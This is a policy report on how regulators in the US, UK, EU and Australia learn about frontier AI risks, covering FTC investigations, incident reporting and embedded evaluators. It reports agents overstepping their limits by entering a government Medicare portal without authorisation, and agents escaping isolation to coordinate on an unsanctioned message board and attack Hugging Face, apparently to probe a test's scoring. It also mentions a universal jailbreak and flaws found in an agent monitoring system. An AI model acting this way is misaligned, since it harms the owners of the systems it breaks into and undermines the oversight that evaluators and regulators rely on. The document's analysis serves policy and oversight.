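Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC does not need to suspect the company of breaking the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the agency could demand reports just to check that companies were obeying the law. This power resembles a supervisor's right to ask questions, but the FTC cannot use section 6(b) to order a company to change a product or delay a launch.

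On 25 January 2024, the FTC used section 6(b) to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In each, a large cloud computing company had invested in an AI developer that needed its computers. In its orders, the FTC asked for the strategic reasons behind the investments and how the investments affected boardroom discussions and decisions about new products, according to ITPro's *FTC announces probe into big name AI investments*.

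FTC staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, almost a year later. The law forbids the agency to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so staff could describe the deals but not reprint the contracts in full. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion and noted that the partners had exchanged much besides money. In an FTC press release, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the report showed how such partnerships can lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI and reveal sensitive information. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) confirms that the report included details of the partnerships that had not been public.

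This shows that an agency can turn confidential answers into useful public findings without an AI law. It also shows that what an agency learns depends on its purpose. If a cloud company receives sensitive technical information from its partner, the FTC will want to know whether that gives the company an unfair advantage over rivals, while a security agency would ask how many of the company's employees could copy the model's weights. The FTC could have covered both questions in one set of orders, but it was studying competition.

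The report's influence was uncertain from the start, because Donald Trump took office three days after it appeared. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who had partly dissented from the report, became the FTC's chairman. The agency still used its section 6(b) power again in September 2025, when it sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested and monitored the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, and how they made money from user engagement. The orders covered the companies' own safety tests before and after release, but only for one kind of harm.

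### The 2026 investigation

The FTC has since begun an investigation with much higher stakes for the companies. A senior official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was looking into the dangers AI developers' technology might pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The official said Ferguson was already concerned before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but that the attack added urgency.

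This investigation is different from a section 6(b) study. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* gives its legal basis as the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency is using civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and can lead to a lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

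The legal basis explains the request for marketing materials. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that its agents could not leave a test environment, and an internal report from the month before described one that had, the two documents together could support a deception case. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If an agent copied a person's records from someone else's website, that person could hardly have avoided the injury, so the unfairness rule might apply even if the developer had never advertised anything.

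On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Testimony lets FTC officials question executives directly and follow up on evasive answers, which the EU's AI Office cannot do when it investigates a model on its own.

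The prospect of a lawsuit will make the companies careful, though, as formal proceedings might in the EU. Anthropic warned in its stock market listing documents that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC also plans to question METR, which both companies used to analyse incidents. METR may know things that the companies' documents don't show, but developers might give outside researchers less access in future if they expect the FTC to demand whatever the researchers find.

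Ferguson has already taken a position on one of the main facts, saying in September that reviews of the logs showed the agents following instructions. He has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test hack someone. That may be a sensible liability rule, but understanding the risk also requires knowing whether the agents went beyond what their developers intended, and investigators trying to assign blame could easily stop before finding that out. As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no action against either company.

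### Risks that neither regulator covers

Existing regulators have binding powers, know how to handle confidential documents, and can start without waiting for a legislature to act. The ICO obtained commitments even from a Chinese developer. But each regulator needs a reason within its own mandate to ask a question, and some of the most serious risks give it only a weak one.

| What a developer might know | Could the ICO ask? | Could the FTC ask? |
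|---|---|---|
| Its training data contains medical records | Yes | Probably, if it misled people about this |
| Its agent copied customers' records from another company | Yes, if UK data protection law applies | Yes, as a possible injury to consumers |
| A safeguard it advertises fails its own tests | Mainly if the safeguard protects personal data | Yes, as possible deception |
| A model it uses only internally could help someone make a biological weapon | No obvious reason | Only with a strained argument about consumers |
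| AI now does most of its research | No obvious reason | Perhaps, in a study of competition |

The last two rows matter most to anyone worried about catastrophe. Section 6(b) is broad enough to cover a company's internal practices, so the FTC might be able to ask about automated research as part of a study of whether such research helps the largest developers stay ahead. It could then learn how much of the research AI does, but it would have little reason to ask whether the company could still control the resulting systems.

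In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, published by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority write that they do not favour or oppose any particular way of releasing a model if the developer meets all regulatory requirements. They advise developers who release an open model trained on personal data to consider that they will not control how others use it. This is sensible privacy advice, but a government deciding whether such a model is too dangerous to release would need to know far more about what the model can do.

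Neither regulator would get that by demanding documents, because it requires testing the model. The AI Security Institute's experts could help the ICO ask developers better questions, but the ICO would still need a data protection reason for asking.

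## What governments were told about the 2026 agent incidents

When the FTC and the ICO began asking about escaped AI agents in autumn 2026, European officials had known about some of the incidents for two months. Australia had just learned that in June an OpenAI agent had entered one of its government websites. OpenAI, the Australian government and outside researchers have since disclosed enough about two of the incidents to compare what OpenAI knew with what it told governments.

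### Medicare and Hugging Face

In June OpenAI had an agent research Australia's public spending on medicines. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent was denied some of the data it asked for, then got into an old portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It copied unpublished health statistics and internal files from the portal. The statistics were totals, and the government believes the agent saw no personal information.

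The agent opened the files on 18 June. OpenAI noticed on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

The email went to a public inbox for reports of software flaws, which staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, learned of the breach on 15 September, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*. A minister learned of it next, followed by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who told the public on 23 September. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,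 about a week before the formal notice. OpenAI had known about the breach for roughly three weeks by then, although Altman may not have.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran from 11 to 13 July, during OpenAI's cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July.

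| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI finds out | 11 August, 54 days later | 20 July, a week after the attack ended |
| The system's owner finds out | 10 September, from OpenAI | By 16 July |
| The public finds out | 23 September | 16 July; OpenAI's role later that month |

OpenAI probably traced the Hugging Face attack faster because the victim had already raised the alarm. Services Australia apparently never noticed the agent, so OpenAI had to find that breach by itself.

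### What METR learned from the internal records

Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but it could not see what the agents had been doing inside OpenAI's test. The testing organisation METR could see this, and it published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. An outsider might have guessed from the scale of the break-in that many agents were involved, but would have had little chance of learning that they were coordinating, or how.

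METR also concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Press accounts had described them as looking for the answers. If the press accounts were right, a developer might only need to store the answers somewhere safer. But if the agents were investigating the scoring, similar behaviour could appear in any test that a program marks automatically, including tests with no answers to steal.

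These findings also complicate the FTC chairman's claim that the logs showed agents following instructions. An agent told to do well in a test may be following that instruction when it joins a message board nobody gave it permission to use. Both accounts could be partly right, and a regulator would need the logs to judge how far each is right.

METR needed OpenAI's records of the agents' messages and reasoning to reach these conclusions. Hugging Face and most governments had much less access. But an investigator who relies on a company for its records cannot easily tell whether they are complete, and METR was examining only one incident. A regulator with legal powers could also have asked for the logs of earlier tests, to find out whether agents had built such a board before without attacking anyone.

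METR published its findings, so any government could read them, but not until 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. By then OpenAI had also known about the Medicare breach for 15 days, and Australia did not learn of it for another 15 days.

### Who heard first

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, and the Commission expected both companies to send more information, according to officials quoted by the Financial Express. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally, but one said the incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their systems.

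The Commission would gain the power to demand documents and impose fines within days, which gave both companies a good reason to be forthcoming. Australia had no comparable law. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

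It is much less clear what American and British authorities heard, or when. Neither government appears to have published a timeline like Australia's. Both have testing bodies that work with OpenAI, and someone may well have phoned them in July. But the autumn inquiries by California's attorney general, the FTC and the ICO suggest that detailed information had not reached every agency that needed it. The testing bodies may have known a great deal and not passed it on.

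### Testing reporting deadlines against the Medicare dates

Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI learned of it only after 54 days and did not report it during the remaining 30. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, could have shortened the delay by at most 30 days.

| Rule | Latest date for the report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
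| None (what happened) | 10 September | 84 |
| Report within 15 days of discovery | 26 August | 69 |
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | 14 August | 57 |
| Report at once on discovery | 11 August | 54 |
| Detect within 7 days, then report within 15 days | 10 July | 22 |
| Detect within 7 days, then report within 72 hours | 28 June | 10 |

Australia would have learned of the incident 32 days sooner with detection within a week and a 15-day reporting deadline than with slower detection and an instant deadline. Counting the deadline from discovery also favours companies that don't look hard for incidents. A law could partly fix this by counting from when the company knew, or should have known, about the incident. But "should have known" means little unless the law also sets out what monitoring companies are expected to do.

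OpenAI says it can now detect incidents faster. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales within 48 hours of another unauthorised access, which the state's premier said involved a crime research database. That is a big improvement on the earlier 84 days, though it is based on the company's own account.

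A detection duty would have drawbacks. Suppose a developer's agents make a million requests to outside websites each day, and its alarm wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would have to review 1,000 false alarms a day. They could make the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more real breaches. A legislature would struggle to choose the right setting, and its choice would soon be out of date.

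A regulator could more easily require developers to keep logs and to state in every incident report what led them to detect the incident and how long detection took. It could then see, for example, that one company usually finds breaches in hours while another takes weeks. A company that reports no incidents is harder to judge, because it may have good controls or poor monitoring. To test such a company, the regulator could arrange an unannounced, harmless simulated breach and time the response.

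Old logs are also worth searching. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. Officials could not check this finding themselves, but Anthropic could report it only because it had kept the records.

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, said reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. OpenAI sent its report to a poorly chosen address, but the government then took five days to pass it to its own cyber agency. If the law gives companies 72 hours to report, the government should have staff ready to read the reports as they arrive.

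### The Rapid Review and the November plan

The Australian government ordered a review the day after Albanese announced the breach. In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for recommendations on what companies should report, at what threshold and through which channels. The terms also covered penalties and the government's own handling of such incidents. The review was meant to inform Australia's work towards common international standards for incident reports. Such standards would help because an agent can enter a system in any country, and its developer would otherwise have to find the right office to report to in each one.

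The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the three that bear most directly on what companies disclose:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions).
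- Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties, including a new offence for a company whose model does harm that it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but their wording is slightly weaker than that. The recommendations create no new duty by themselves (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

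The government has not published the review's findings. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Marles said the full report shows that Australia's existing cyber protections are really good. Outsiders can't check this claim. For old portals at least, it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the agency seems to have learned of the breach from the developer of the agent responsible. The government has since switched off the portal involved.

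The government also announced a plan that goes further than the recommendations. As Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains, companies that want to operate in Australia with the most advanced models would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
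- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- respond as standards and rules change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The first duty is the most relevant to Medicare. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it. Security controls during development could also include the monitoring that would have detected the agent in June.

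The plan does not yet define "incident" or "rapidly". Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor and did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws. If companies had to report only serious harm, they could leave a nearly identical breach next year unreported. It would be better to require a report whenever an agent enters a system without authorisation, whatever it finds there. The agent in June happened to find statistics, but the same behaviour on another old portal might have exposed patients' records.

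Australia is unlikely to have the law soon. In September Charlton hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027, but by November the government planned to introduce them in 2027.

### Limited-use protection

Australia already has some limited-use protections, which restrict how regulators can use information that companies report. The parliamentary committee on AI wants to extend them to frontier developers. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report recommends barring regulators from imposing penalties using information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still impose penalties based on their own independent investigations.

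The committee's early advice to Albanese, in October, had covered information that companies disclose voluntarily. Protecting that information encourages disclosure, because a company that expects punishment can stay silent. The case for protection is weaker when the law requires a report, since silence is then an offence. But it does not disappear, because a company can comply with a short report (OpenAI's first notice about Medicare was five paragraphs long) that leaves out whatever its lawyers find most worrying.

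The argument for protection is strongest for near misses. Suppose an agent tries an old password on a hospital's system and the password fails. Nobody is hurt, and only the developer knows about the attempt. The developer has little reason to report it if doing so can only cause trouble. But if four developers each reported five such attempts, officials might see that most of the 20 involved forgotten accounts on old systems, and could warn every hospital before an attempt succeeded.

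The main argument against protection is that it weakens accountability. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thinks the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. Recommendations 4 and 8 of the Rapid Review are also in tension. An executive who might be prosecuted for failing to prevent harm will examine any promise of protection closely before approving a candid report.

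Australia's law will have to define what counts as an independent investigation, and the committee's recommendation leaves a good deal of room for argument about the definition. In the Medicare case, nearly all the evidence about why the breach happened was in OpenAI's logs, and the government knew to ask for them only because OpenAI had reported the breach. If the law protected only the words of the report, a regulator could demand the logs and use those instead, so companies would gain very little by being candid. If it protected everything that officials found because of the report, a company could escape most penalties by reporting first.

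### Evidence from aviation

American aviation has used a similar protection for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never got the warning.

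The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Many pilots did not trust their regulator to run it, so NASA took over in 1976 as a neutral recipient. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns, and FAA rules forbid using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient, but it doesn't prove that the reports made flying safer, since many other things improved over the same period. The reports also can't establish how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

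The FAA can still use other evidence to establish a violation that someone has reported, and it waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within 10 days of when they became aware of it, or should have. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have had until 21 August at the latest to report the Medicare breach, and would have missed the deadline by 20 days. A similar condition would suit Australia. Head Topics reports that companies there are expected to receive some protection if they report on time, but the government's published plan doesn't mention any.

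For companies reporting failures in products they want to keep selling, the FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer comparison than pilots reporting their own mistakes, but a less encouraging one. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying the planes before it had inspected them all. FAA inspectors who objected took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million.

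The FAA had the information it needed but acted as if disclosure had solved the problem. Australia could reduce this risk by protecting companies only from penalties, so the regulator could still use a report to order a company to suspend a test or repair its monitoring. It could also follow NASA's example and send near-miss reports to the AI Safety Institute, which would look for patterns and publish them without naming companies. The new regulator would handle actual breaches.

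## Evaluators working inside AI companies

METR could explain how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave it the records afterwards. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Such an evaluator might have noticed the agents' message board while the test was still running. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let embedded evaluators in. The companies have chosen the evaluators themselves, and the terms they have announced don't appear to require a report to any government.

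### What evaluators could see from inside

Outside reviewers already see some confidential material. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Reviewers can find serious faults this way. In May 2026, METR found that part of a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of model use that had a poor sample size and vague questions (METR, 2026). An evaluator inside the company could look for better evidence than a survey, such as logs of the model's daily work.

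A short test before release can miss late changes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have tried the same attack on the fix the day the engineers made it.

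Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. Suppose a partly trained model does alarmingly well on a test of whether it can hide its actions. The team decides that the test was badly designed, rewrites it and gets a reassuring result, and only the second result goes into the risk report. A regulator could ask for the first result only if they knew it existed. An evaluator who was in the meeting where the team decided to rewrite the test would know about both results. They would also know which engineers objected and why, which might be more informative than either score.

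Evaluators could also see how a company uses its unreleased models, while governments mostly have to rely on the company's own account. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

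On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting permanent embedded evaluators. They were the first step in his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei said they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman soon made the same pledge for OpenAI.

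Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days later. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture seems not to meet that standard. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

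METR is much more independent. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*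 reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share the designs where the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This right is valuable because readers will at least know when something important is missing. METR probably had to bargain for it, since CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

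Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate tier for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

### OpenAI's narrower assessments

OpenAI had tried embedding evaluators on a small scale before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected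 its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose the redacted material on their own.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the organisations' tasks, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists many of the terms.

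| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
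| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These projects are useful, and OpenAI is giving the assessors some material that few outsiders have seen, including unreleased models and training data. But this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. As thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei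 gave to embedded evaluators.

The rules on interviews are a particular weakness. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a monitoring alarm for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. And if the engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her, so she might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

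OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if the company is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators.

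### The White House Accord's auditor

In late September the largest American AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each would work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC reports that the accord did not settle who would pay the auditors and evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

The Accord appears to have no separate auditor. OpenAI said publicly that its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord, and Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access. A company can apparently satisfy this part of the Accord with evaluators it chose, working within a scope it agreed to. The government would then know that an evaluation had taken place and could read whatever the evaluator published.

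### Do evaluators need to be in the building?

The United States already has public officials working inside one industry it considers dangerous, nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have offices at the plants, as part of a system that lets supervisors demand nearly any company document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Anthropic prefers to compare its own scheme to bank examiners and admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government, so the government keeps what they learn even if a company stops cooperating.

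Supporters of continuous supervision for AI companies argue that basing inspectors on site is the least important part of the nuclear model. Nuclear inspectors need to be at the plant because a reactor is a physical process. Financial supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and practice differs between countries. One American bank regulator stations staff permanently in banks, while British regulators tend not to. AI seems closer to finance, because the evidence consists mostly of code, test results and messages. Supporters think it matters more that information arrives continuously and that the same people have time to get to know one company well. On this view, supervisors would need to be on site mainly when they inspect a model's internal workings, since moving the weights elsewhere would make them easier to steal.

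OpenAI's pilot supports this argument. The two researchers were on site, but they were accompanied and stayed for only three weeks. A remote evaluator who could read OpenAI's Slack for a year would probably have learned more about how the company makes decisions.

The argument is weaker for things that people don't write down. Banks forbid staff to discuss work on personal email or messaging services so that supervisors can get access to their communications, but two bankers can still talk privately in the corridor. An evaluator working in an AI company's office might overhear a similar conversation, or an uneasy engineer might approach the evaluator over lunch. Such an approach only helps if the engineer can speak without first notifying her employer. A government drafting a law on evaluators should therefore give the right to private conversations priority over office space.

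### Who learns from the evaluation

Embedded evaluators can make a company safer without teaching the government anything. If they find a flaw in a monitoring system and the company fixes it, the public is better protected. But officials would not know how long the flaw had existed, whether other developers had the same one, or what to ask about in the future, so they would be no better at judging the next model.

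Even the evaluators may be unable to compare confidential findings across AI companies the way bank examiners do across banks. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Clubic reports that METR's embedded team at Anthropic is walled off from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects trade secrets, but it may mean that nobody can compare findings from the two companies unless a regulator receives both sets.

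The main designs differ in who controls the evaluators and who hears from them.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators | The company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The company; the public gets what the agreement allows |
| Private evaluators with a duty to report | The company from an approved list, or the government | Ideally a fee on all developers | The company and the government |
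| Public officials | The government | Taxpayers, or a fee on all developers | The government, which decides what to publish |

Private evaluators are the quickest to arrange. They can also criticize a company bluntly in public, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, whereas bank examiners keep most of their criticism confidential. But the company can narrow the scope of an evaluation or decline to renew the agreement, so an evaluator that depends on continued access has a reason to be careful about criticizing it.

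A duty to report would fix much of this with fairly little added burden. The law could require evaluators to send their full findings to the regulator when they send them to the company, and to tell the regulator about every redaction and every access request the company refused. In OpenAI's pilot, officials would have had all 61 pages and could then have asked four other developers whether their monitoring had similar flaws.

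Amodei has moved some way towards this design. In June he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives five principles for legislation, and the third is embedded evaluators with employee-level access, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An agency needs evidence to decide whether to block a model, so a law of this kind would be hard to run without some duty to report.

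Employees may be less frank with an evaluator who passes everything on. The FTC's plan to question METR raises the same problem. Limiting how an evaluator's interview notes can be used would reduce it.

Governments would learn the most if public officials served as the evaluators, because the officials would know how a finding came about as well as what it was. An official who had spent a year inside one developer could later help write the rules for all of them. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress takes this approach. It is also the slowest option, and it would expose officials to the capture and political pressure that have troubled bank supervision. To get some of the benefit sooner, a government could place one or two of its own staff on each private evaluation team, where they could learn from the work without leading it.

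### Australia's proposal for models trained abroad

The Australian parliamentary committee on AI wants embedded evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. According to Piper Alderman, the committee suggests that companies training their models offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. This option is important because an Australian law could not easily place evaluators inside a company's offices in San Francisco.

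It makes sense for several countries to rely on one team. A developer could hardly give desks and Slack accounts to evaluators from 20 governments, and each extra team would increase the risk of a leak. But the institutes mostly test models and see little of how companies behave internally. If Australia accepted a British test of a finished model as equivalent to an embedded evaluation, it would learn nothing about the training run in which an agent entered the Medicare portal.

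Australia would also need a right to the findings. The White House could ask a developer to hold back an evaluator's report, as it did with models meant for Britain's institute. An agreement between the institutes could specify which findings each receives and how soon. Without one, Australian officials might have to wait for the public summary even if the developer complied fully with Australian law.

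## Barriers of staff, security and law

Even if Australian officials gained a right to read what evaluators find inside a US developer, they would still need experts who could understand the findings, systems that could keep the findings secure, and laws that let the right people see them. Every government that has tried to learn about AI risks from developers has fallen short on at least one of these.

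### Staff and pay

Britain has the largest government team working on AI safety, the AI Security Institute. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts its staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and says the government granted it £240 million in 2025. The grant would last about three and a half years at that rate. The American testing center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure according to the Associated Press.

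In July 2026 the EU AI Office had 145 staff, but only about half of them worked on enforcement. A Commission official counted 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Two other reports give similar counts, with 36 people in the team that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 71 in the two teams together (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

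Accounts of the Office's growth differ more. The Associated Press' *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people as enforcement began. But the official told Soares that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget, and Politis expected about 40 contract positions to open during 2027. The Office therefore seems to have begun using its new powers without the extra staff. The European Parliament approved the budget on 25 November, according to Libnanews' *Parliament adopts budget 2027, last year of current framework*, but that doesn't show whether the Office got all 38 posts. Even with all of them, the two units would have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are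 plaguing the EU AI Office*.

| | Staff | Budget | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200 | About £66 million a year (roughly $89 million) | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 |
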